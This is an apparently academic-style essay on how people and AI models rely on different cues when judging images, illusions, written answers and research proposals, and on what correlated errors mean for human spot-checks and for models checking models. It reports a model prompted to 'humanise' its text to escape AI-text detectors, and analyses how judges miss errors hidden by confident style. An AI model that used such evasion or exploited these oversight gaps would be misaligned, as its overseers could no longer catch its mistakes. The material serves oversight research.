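An adversarial example is an image altered to change a model's answer, in a way so small that people typically can't see it. Golan and colleagues treat it as a special case of a controversial image, with the correct answer in place of the second network's answer. A late-layer metamer is nearly the reverse, because it looks different to people but leaves the model's response almost the same.

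| Compared with the original photograph | Person's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Same | Different |
| Late-layer metamer | Different | Same |

The table looks like a double dissociation. The images show that the two judges respond to different things, but they are a poor measure of which judge is more fragile, because the researchers searched a vast number of possible images for ones that produce these results in a particular network, and nobody ran such a search on the person.

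Images computed for a network can sometimes influence people's judgments too. Golan and colleagues note that when the permitted change is large, people may agree with the network about the new content. Their own images offer some evidence of this. Some of their networks had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns to give the right answer on adversarial examples. Images computed for one of these networks contained traces of digits, and people tended to read them as the network did. This doesn't show how much people are influenced by changes too small to notice.

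In Feather and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training also made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted adversarial examples did not reliably have the most recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, which could be chance). A network may therefore stop reacting to changes people can't see and still ignore changes people find obvious.

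### Familiar illusions with a different answer

Vision-language models can also fail to respond to an obvious change because they have memorized the usual answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. Models often correctly answer that the two are equal, but that answer could come from the circles' sizes in the image or from descriptions of the illusion in the training data.

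In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by altering 27 illusions so that the textbook answer became wrong, for instance by making the circles really differ in size. As a control, they made the same changes to images without the pattern that causes the illusion. A model had to answer both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly to get credit, so random guessing would score 25%.

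| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% |

GPT-5's score of 4% is far below chance, so it was not just guessing. Trouble detecting small differences could explain part of the drop, because a model that misses them will keep answering "same". But GPT-5 answered 52% of the altered controls correctly, so it could often detect a change of that kind when the picture did not resemble a famous illusion.

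Sun and colleagues summarise the comparison by dividing the drop on illusions by the drop on controls:

illusion multiplier = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |original control − altered control|

The ratio is about 87 / 44, or 2.0, for GPT-5 and 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.1. Sun and colleagues interpret Claude's score as a competition between memory and perception. However, a model with no memory of illusions could also score 1.0, because the alteration would reduce its performance no more with the illusion than without it. The evidence for recall is therefore much stronger for GPT-5.

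Once the alterations reached a certain strength, people spotted them about 95% of the time, but many models still gave the familiar answer. It is less clear how the models' accuracy changed with strength. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 0% to 5% on altered illusions at every strength, but also that OpenAI's larger models scored 45% to 55% at half strength. Accuracy on the controls often fell as the alteration grew, which is odd because a larger difference should be easier to see.

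When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on size illusions rose from 2% to 66% on altered images but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switched from recall to visual analysis. It still scored 100% on the original controls, so the instructions had not simply made it say "different" more often. The model may have made the same mistake as people do once it relied on the image. If so, its earlier 98% came from knowing the textbook answer, and a reviewer who checked only the original images would have wrongly concluded that the model saw them accurately.

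The models in this experiment date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models. The method is still useful because it needs no access to a model's internal workings.

### Visual questions that people find easy

More recent models still make mistakes on simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 questions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 86%.

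Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. If a model misreads the picture, thinking for longer about the wrong description may not help.

The 73% depends partly on how many visual questions the test contains, and it doesn't mean that models misread 73% of pictures. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and kept those on which a failure would seem shocking. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. It also doesn't show which cue led to a mistake, because it doesn't remove or alter cues one at a time.

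Other tests from the same month suggest that the weaknesses are uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 basic visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed another model on colour perception. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests how well people and models combine local cues into a whole. Seven people averaged 66%. The best model scored 88% to their 71% on one family of images, but only 18% to their 89% on another. The human figures for single families are rough because the test has only 120 images divided among 12 families, but the 71-point gap is too large for that alone to explain.

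### Are computed images too artificial?

People don't encounter late-layer metamers in ordinary use, so a critic could say that these images reveal nothing about it. The objection has some force. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that networks often resemble people on natural images and sounds, and differ from them mainly on unfamiliar ones. Golan and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed on ordinary images, so results from specially built images may not carry over.

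Agreement on ordinary images or sounds is weak evidence that two judges work alike. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and adversarially trained networks made nearly identical predictions of brain responses to natural sounds.

The images also don't have to look strange. The face experiment included photorealistic faces. For each type of face, the networks ranked in largely the same order whether the pairs were random or chosen to cause disagreement, so optimisation need not distort the result. Realism does matter, because the order changed between simple synthetic faces and photorealistic ones. Altered illusions are a more everyday case, since they can be as simple as a drawing of two unequal circles.

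People and models also disagree on existing tests that contain no optimised images. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared them on established sets of questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people missed. People agreed with one another on only 70% of the questions they missed, compared with 88% of those that both they and the model got right. Some of the human errors may therefore reflect ambiguous or very difficult questions.

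Computed images can therefore show that a person and a model use different information, but not how often the difference will change an answer in practice. To estimate how often it will, researchers need a representative sample of the images the model will judge, including unusual ones.

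## Written answers with altered style, confidence and spelling

Language models now often grade other models' written answers, and people check some of the grades. A judge may respond to an answer's length, polish or confidence as well as its correctness. These features often occur together in ordinary answers, so a person and a model can give similar grades for different reasons.

Researchers can test what a judge relies on by keeping a text's content fixed and changing its style, for instance by making the tone more confident, the answer longer or the formatting neater. If the grade changes, the judge was relying on style. They can also insert an error without changing the style. If the grade stays the same, the judge missed the error or didn't think it mattered.

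Suppose someone asks whether pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains. The correct answer is that it does, because water boils at a lower temperature there. The wrong answer is that it takes less time. Each answer can be written confidently, with no hedge, or hesitantly, beginning with "I'm not sure, but I think". The grades below are invented and out of 10.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
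| Correct and confident | 8 | 8 |
| Correct but hesitant | 5 | 8 |
| Wrong but confident | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 5 | 3 |

The person deducts 3 points for hesitation but none for the error, while the model deducts 5 points for the error but none for hesitation. A spot-check with only confident correct answers and hesitant wrong ones would miss this difference, since both judges prefer the correct ones. The judges disagree when they compare a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one, which is the written equivalent of a cue-conflict image.

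Testing only whether grades stay the same, or only whether they change, can mislead. For example, a judge who gives every answer a 7 is unaffected by style but also fails to lower the grade for an error.

### Errors that people missed in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects people by giving five language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Paid online crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of those themselves. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

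| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. In cautious answers, crowdworkers flagged errors a little over half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers they did so less than a tenth as often.

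The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers checked, at a typical rate of just over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Many of them may have relied on tone instead of checking. However, they reported factual errors about equally often in answers written in simple (5.1%) and complex (4.4%) language, so not every change of style had this effect.

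However, the experiment varied content as well as tone, because the models wrote new answers for each tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers' checks are meant to correct for such differences, but they cover few answers. Their percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference of 12 points with a standard error of about 7. Assertive answers may therefore not have contained more errors, but the checks don't suggest that they contained fewer, which the crowdworkers' marks would imply.

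A cleaner test would take one finished answer and change only the words that express confidence, but even this can change the meaning. "The drug caused the rash" and "the drug may have caused the rash" make different claims, and a careful grader could have good reason to prefer one. Inserting an error can also make a sentence sound odd, so that a judge reacts to the wording without noticing the mistake. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking separate readers whether two versions say the same thing, and by including a control edit that swaps one phrase for a neutral equivalent.

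Hosking and colleagues also mixed in answers written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions asked whether the answer was true regardless of the request. A poor first impression seems to have affected judgments that should have been separate. When a reviewer marks a "factual error", that is therefore weak evidence that they checked the facts.

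People's preference for confident answers may also make the models they train sound more confident. Answers that crowdworkers found more assertive generally received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which was trained with rewards for answers people are likely to prefer, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

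Model judges have similar weaknesses. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists length, cited authorities, emotional tone and the order of the answers among the features that may sway them. The list doesn't show that people and models respond differently, because that would require giving both the same altered answers, and Hosking and colleagues tested only people.

### Paraphrased articles and detectors of AI text

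Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave people and machines the same altered texts, although the task was to tell whether an AI had written them. The human experts were five people who often used language models for writing or editing. Each of five rounds had 60 new articles, half by human journalists and half by a model given the same headlines. In one round the AI articles were also paraphrased, and in another the researchers prompted the model to "humanise" its writing to escape detection.

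The table gives the share of AI articles that each judge caught in four of the rounds. GPT-4o and o1-pro, both from OpenAI, wrote the articles. The last row shows GPT-4o as a judge, using a guide that the researchers compiled from the experts' explanations.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, average | 93% | 95% | 79% | 74% |
| Experts, majority vote | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
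| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 87% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 73% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with the guide | 100% | 100% | 80% | 3% |

Paraphrasing made no visible difference to the experts, but Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which had caught every unparaphrased article, missed 13 and 12 of the 30 paraphrased ones. These two programs estimate how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, which paraphrasing changes directly. Pangram, GPTZero and GPT-4o with the guide did no worse on the paraphrased articles. The divide is therefore between judges that rely on predictable wording and judges that can use other evidence, rather than between people and machines.

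Each round used new articles, so some of the differences between columns could come from the articles themselves. For example, GPT-4o with no guide and step-by-step reasoning caught 63% of the ordinary AI articles but, unexpectedly, 97% of the paraphrased ones. Either the paraphrased set was easier, or paraphrasing removed one cue and strengthened another. Testing the same articles before and after paraphrasing would distinguish these explanations.

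The experts said they relied on words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", on formulaic structure and on a lack of originality. Given the guide to these cues, GPT-4o detected 80% of o1-pro's ordinary articles but almost none of the humanised ones, while the experts lost only 5 points on average. The experts may have used cues they never wrote down, or GPT-4o may have failed to recognise the subtler ones on the list. Either way, asking reviewers what they look for is a poor substitute for altering the text and checking whether their verdicts change.

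The majority vote hides large differences between the experts. One of them assumed informal writing meant a human author, and caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the humanised ones. Another looked mainly for overused words but did not know which ones Claude overuses. This person missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly attributed 30% of the human ones in that round to AI. Neither mistake affected the majority vote much, because the other experts did not make it.

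Russell and colleagues also tested four people with little or no experience of using language models for writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 5, close to the experts' 4.4. As with the deepfake videos, one could not tell from the judges' confidence that they lacked a usable cue.

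### Scrambled letters

Other alterations make a text hard to read. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled the letters within words, so that "clinching his first green jacket" became "gnclcinhi ish ifsrt nereg ecatkj". This might badly confuse a language model, because it receives text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words, and scrambling breaks familiar words into unfamiliar fragments.

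Cao and colleagues asked models to restore 418 passages from news stories too recent for the models to have memorised. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn a text back into the original, before and after the model's attempt:

recovery rate = 1 − (edits needed after / edits needed before)

If a scrambled sentence is 40 edits from the original and the model's version is 2 edits away, the recovery rate is 95%. GPT-4 scored above 95% whether the scrambling moved every letter, kept the first letter of each word in place, or kept both the first and last in place. The other models did much worse as the scrambling became more severe.

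A second test asked questions about scrambled passages. A model can sometimes answer such questions without the passage, so Cao and colleagues also replaced the letters with random ones and used the resulting accuracy as a baseline:

performance kept = (scrambled − random) / (original − random)

For example, a model that is right 95% of the time with the original passage, 85% with the scrambled one and 45% with random letters gains 50 points from the original and 40 from the scrambled version, so it keeps 80% of the gain. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its gain when every word was scrambled. On mathematical word problems, its accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%, while the older GPT-3.5's fell from 53% to 30%.

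Cao and colleagues say that fully scrambled text is a serious challenge even for people. This is probably true, but they tested no people, so how much worse people would do is unknown. They also note that the popular claim that people can easily read scrambled words whose first and last letters stay in place began as an internet meme, though people can do it to some extent.

Even a measured drop in human performance would be weak evidence of how people grade answers, because scrambling makes the text harder to read. Turning the page upside down would have the same problem. It would slow a person down and would not affect a model that receives typed characters, but a person who kept reading would presumably judge the argument much as before. Reading has no close counterpart to face inversion, which disrupts people's judgment even though they can still see the evidence.

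Shuffling the steps of an argument while leaving every sentence intact might better test whether a judge follows how the steps connect. A judge who does would object to the new order, while one who checks each sentence separately would hardly react. But shuffling also makes the argument worse, so a lower grade could be correct.

### Agreement with experts on research proposals

Many questions that people would like models to judge have no agreed answer, so researchers often measure how well a model agrees with experts instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for model-written proposals in AI safety research.

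Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, and every other model's agreement rate was within the range that guessing could produce.

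Many ways of judging could produce an agreement rate of 60%. Suppose the researchers always prefer the more practical proposal, which is also the shorter one in 60% of pairs. A model that always picks the shorter proposal would match Fable 5's score without assessing practicality.

Baig and colleagues altered the models' input, and these tests reveal more than the scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points, although the order carries no information about quality. The models most sensitive to order also tended to agree least with the researchers.

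The other alteration removed the question that had prompted each proposal. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' written justifications still rested mainly on this in 42% of cases when two proposals came from the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

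Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs, compared with about 9 expected from guessing. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Fable 5 following a cue the researchers had deliberately set aside.

A rise in agreement can be misleading too. Some models scored higher when given examples of the researchers' earlier preferences. Baig and colleagues read the justifications and found that models with examples often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such a shortcut could predict these ten researchers' verdicts but be useless for judging anyone else's proposals.

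Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although they were among the best at carrying out multi-step tasks. The lowest-scoring model agreed with the researchers about 41% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even this shortfall may be noise. If it held up on more pairs, it would suggest that the model favoured qualities that the researchers disliked.

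The experts do not all use the same cues either. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but about a fifth arose because researchers weighted importance, practicality and novelty differently. One reader, commenting on *TASTE*, estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% agreement rate comes from pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, so agreement would probably be lower on proposals closer in quality.

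Disagreement with the researchers also does not show that a model is wrong, because the test compares its verdicts with their preferences, not with how the research turned out. Scoring proposals by their results could show which judge is more often right, but not which cues either one used.

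## What a mismatch means for human spot-checks of model judgments

Suppose a perturbation test shows that a reviewer and a model rely on different cues. This difference makes it easier for the reviewer to catch the model's errors in a spot-check, but harder to tell why the model was right. Whether the mismatch is a problem therefore depends on what the spot-check is for.

Suppose a machine sorts mangoes by colour and a buyer checks some of them by squeezing. When the machine rejects a ripe mango because it is green, the buyer feels that it is soft and catches the mistake. A buyer who also went by colour would have agreed with the machine. But after seeing the machine sort 100 mangoes correctly, the buyer who squeezes may not know that it will fail on a variety that stays green when ripe.

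If the human checker is always right, checks a random sample, and keeps getting the same kinds of items, the sample's error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate among the unchecked judgments, whatever the model relies on. What the model relies on matters when the kinds of items change, or when someone has to decide which items the model should judge.

People decide whether to trust a model by generalising from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to get another one right. They used 18,972 of these judgments to predict which questions people would trust a model with. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than weaker ones, because people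 became overconfident after a few good answers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a test designed for people is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

For yes-or-no judgments, we can calculate how many errors a reviewer will miss. Let p be the share of items that the model gets wrong and q the share that the reviewer gets wrong. Give each judge a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer. The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of items that both get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

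covariance = P(both wrong) − pq

The correlation between the errors, φ (phi), is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives:

P(both wrong) = pq + φ × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

When the model and the reviewer both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so the spot-check misses the error. The table assumes that the model is wrong on 10% of items and the reviewer on 20%, which makes the square root √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12.

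| φ | Missed errors, share of all items | Model's errors caught | False alarms, share of all items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 70% |
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 18% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 12% | 86% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

When human and model error rates are fixed, a spot-check that misses more of the model's errors shows higher agreement, so it looks better. For judgments with two possible verdicts, agreement equals 1 − p − q + 2 × P(both wrong), where p and q are the two error rates. Each additional percentage point of missed errors therefore raises agreement by two points.

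In the last row, the reviewer repeats every mistake the model makes. The two disagree on 10% of items, and the model is right on all of those items. Someone who took the reviewer's answers as the truth would estimate the model's error rate at 10%, which is the true rate, but would then change only answers that were already right.

Athreya and Malladi show that error consistency, κ, is a rescaled version of the same covariance. In the row where φ is 0.5, κ is 0.46.

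Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge who marks 90% of a model's answers correctly may still overestimate or underestimate the model's accuracy by up to 10 points. Correct answers from a better source can remove this bias, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model, the judge's verdicts can at best halve the number of correct answers needed. The paper is about model judges, but its proof applies equally to people, so human spot-checks are seriously limited when the model outperforms its reviewers.

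### How much do people's errors overlap with models' errors?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation φ on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, including some about whether a model was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

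Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of all the questions. If their errors were unrelated to Sonnet's, they should also have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but they were right on only 36.7%. Comparing answers might still have exposed some of Sonnet's other errors, because a committee and Sonnet can give different wrong answers when a question has more than two possible answers.

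The overlap was greater when committees had help from the model. Committees whose members saw Sonnet's three most likely answers were right on 20.6% of the questions it got wrong, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. When Gemini instead divided each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't prove that the help caused the change.

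Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found much the same in an earlier experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave people a model's two best answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The deepfake experiment is more encouraging. The model was wrong or undecided on 10 of the 50 videos, and Groh and colleagues report that the crowd got 8 of those right. φ is between about −0.09 and 0.09, depending on which participants are averaged, so the crowd caught about as many errors as an independent judge would.

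The crowd caught eight of the model's ten errors, but this is weak evidence about ordinary spot-checks. With only ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 49% to 94%. In six of the eight catches the model was undecided, and a sensible system would flag those cases without a reviewer. The crowd's verdict also averaged many people's answers, whereas a typical spot-check has one reviewer, and individuals were less accurate than the crowd. Finally, people gave these answers before seeing the model's predictions, and wrong predictions then swayed many of them.

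### Why random checks seldom reveal a cue

Checking ordinary items is a poor way to find out what a judge relies on. If outline and fur point to the same animal in 98% of photographs, a random sample of 100 contains about two in which they conflict. The chance of getting none is 13%, and the chance of getting at most one is 40%. A model that relies entirely on fur would be right 98% of the time, and the reviewer would have almost no evidence of which cue it used. If the model later had to sort photographs in which the cues conflict 30% of the time, its error rate would rise from 2% to 30%.

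If the reviewer also relies on fur, even the two informative photographs don't help, because both judges give the same wrong answer. The right answer would have to come from another source, such as the animal's owner.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of a model's errors as the model improves and its errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have very serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

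Perturbed and cue-conflict items can show which cues a judge relies on. Every photograph that combines the outline of one animal with the fur of another is informative, because its maker knows which animal each cue indicates. However, the human and the model must both be able to recognise both cues, and Kim and colleagues found that many of the best-known cue-conflict images don't meet this condition.

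These items measure reliance, not how often it will cause an error. A rough estimate of the errors that a reviewer will miss because of one misleading cue needs three quantities:

missed errors = share of items where the cues conflict × share of those where the model follows the misleading cue × share of those where the reviewer does too

If the cues conflict on 2% of items and the model follows the misleading cue on 90% of those, the model is wrong on 1.8% of all items. A reviewer who follows the misleading cue on 10% of these errors misses errors on 0.18% of all items, and a reviewer who follows it on 90% misses them on 1.6%. If the cues conflicted on 30% of items, the figures would be 2.7% and 24%. These estimates assume that both the model and the reviewer treat real conflicts as they treat artificial ones.

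Another option is to check the ordinary items that the model is most likely to have misjudged. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. They trained a detector on the models' internal activity to find accepted claims that were likely to be false. Of the 10% it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The detector was much less accurate on kinds of claim it had not been trained on.

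Gorbett and colleagues also found some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked two models about opposite claims in separate questions, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method can't detect consistent errors, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

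### When the checker is another model

Because human checks are slow and expensive, developers often have one model check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues studied what happens when the two models make similar mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure, CAPA, has the same formula as error consistency but calculates agreement differently.

Unlike error consistency, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives 80% to A and 20% to B, and another gives 60% to A and 40% to B, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

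The expected agreement is how often two models would agree by chance if they gave the right option the same average probability as the real models and split the rest evenly among the wrong options. For two models that average 70% on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² / 3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model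 in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

They then compared 130 models of varying ability, each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If this trend continues, models will become less useful for checking other models just as errors become harder for people to find.

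Both results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They point out that proving a causal effect would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The basic mechanism should carry over to people. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept "Sydney" from a model, as would a model reviewer with the same belief. The size of the effect may not carry over, and neither may the trend, because models can grow more like one another without growing more like people. In 2020, for example, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and two quite differently designed networks on cue-conflict images. They found an error consistency of 0.71 between the two networks, 0.33 between people, and about 0.07 between people and either network.

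The gap may be narrowing. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* found that, on the same kind of images, vision-language models made more human-like errors than networks trained on ImageNet did. If so, people would be losing some of their value as an independent check.

### The case for a reviewer with different cues

A mismatch is arguably harmless or even welcome. Deepfake reviewers are unlikely to see many upside-down videos, so a difference that appears only on those videos will rarely affect a verdict. When reviewers do rely on different cues from the model in ordinary use, they are less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

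This argument is largely right about catching errors, but different methods do not guarantee unrelated errors, because some items are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

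Independence is also worthless without accuracy. Someone who tosses a coin has errors unrelated to the model's and "catches" half of them, while also rejecting half of the correct answers. A less extreme comparison has a model that is wrong on 10% of items and a choice of two reviewers:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's error rate | 10% | 40% |
| φ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model's errors caught | 54% | 60% |
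| False alarms, share of all items | 5% | 36% |

Reviewer B catches slightly more errors but raises about seven times as many false alarms. Most organisations would do better with A, despite the overlap.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They call the benefit largely illusory, but whether it is depends on how many errors there are to catch. With the error rates in the first table of this section, the same fall in correlation would reduce missed errors only from 6.3% to 5.1% of items, but the reviewer would catch 49% of the model's errors instead of 37%.

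When human and model judges rely on different cues, they also produce disagreements that someone has to settle. In Shi and colleagues' data, choosing the right answer whenever either the committee or Sonnet had it would have given 78% accuracy, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. They tried many rules for choosing between the two, mostly based on confidence, and on average even the best rules did no better than the more accurate judge. A disagreement is useful only if it leads to a better source of evidence, such as a biopsy or a second expert.

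The model may also be correctly using a cue that the reviewer can't see. For example, fine detail outside the regions that radiologists marked might be a real sign of cancer. The reviewer may then overrule a correct answer, or learn to defer to the model and stop checking.

A mismatch may make the human reviewer a better check on the model, so it doesn't justify removing the reviewer. But there is good reason to distrust the reviewer's sense of where the model will succeed, and to test the model separately before using it on new kinds of items.

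### Does a perturbation result predict which errors reviewers miss?

No published experiment seems to have measured which cues a person and a model rely on, used those cues to predict which of the model's ordinary errors the person will miss, and then checked the prediction. The experiments on errors that people miss did not measure cues, and most of the perturbation experiments did not observe reviewers doing ordinary checks.

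The closest evidence is Geirhos and colleagues' additional analysis of four networks with different shape biases. Networks with a stronger shape bias made errors more like people's. But the analysis used only cue-conflict images, on which any answer other than the shape counted as an error. A network that follows shape more often is therefore also closer to people in accuracy, which by itself allows a higher κ. The blurring experiments also showed that shape bias can keep rising while error consistency falls.

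In the deepfake experiment, the same people and model judged both altered and unaltered videos. People and the model were vulnerable to different alterations, and their errors on unaltered videos did not noticeably overlap, as one would expect if a mismatch in cues makes errors more independent. But the experiment compares people with only one model, which made only ten errors. Until someone runs a direct test, a perturbation result gives reason to look for a particular kind of missed error but doesn't measure how common it is.

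### How to test a checking arrangement

Amoei and colleagues propose a hospital audit that could serve as a starting point, although they have not yet run it. Clinicians diagnose each case without help, the model judges the same case, and the audit compares both answers with an agreed correct one. Each case then falls into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong.

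Amoei and colleagues give an example of 1,000 cases in which only the model is wrong on 6%, only the clinician on 8%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%, so the overlap is 2.1 times as large as expected. They suggest rejecting a model if this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2. That seems too strict when errors are rare. The clinician in the example still catches 80% of the model's errors, compared with 90.5% if the errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues also calculate that even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits. The share of errors caught, alongside the number of false alarms, is a more useful basis for the decision.

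The following design adds perturbations to such an audit, so that it also tests which cues the judges rely on.

1. Choose a cue that the model might plausibly use and that could mislead it in the intended setting. The model's past errors are a good source of ideas, as are differences between the places where it was trained and where it will work. Write down which errors you expect the reviewers to miss.

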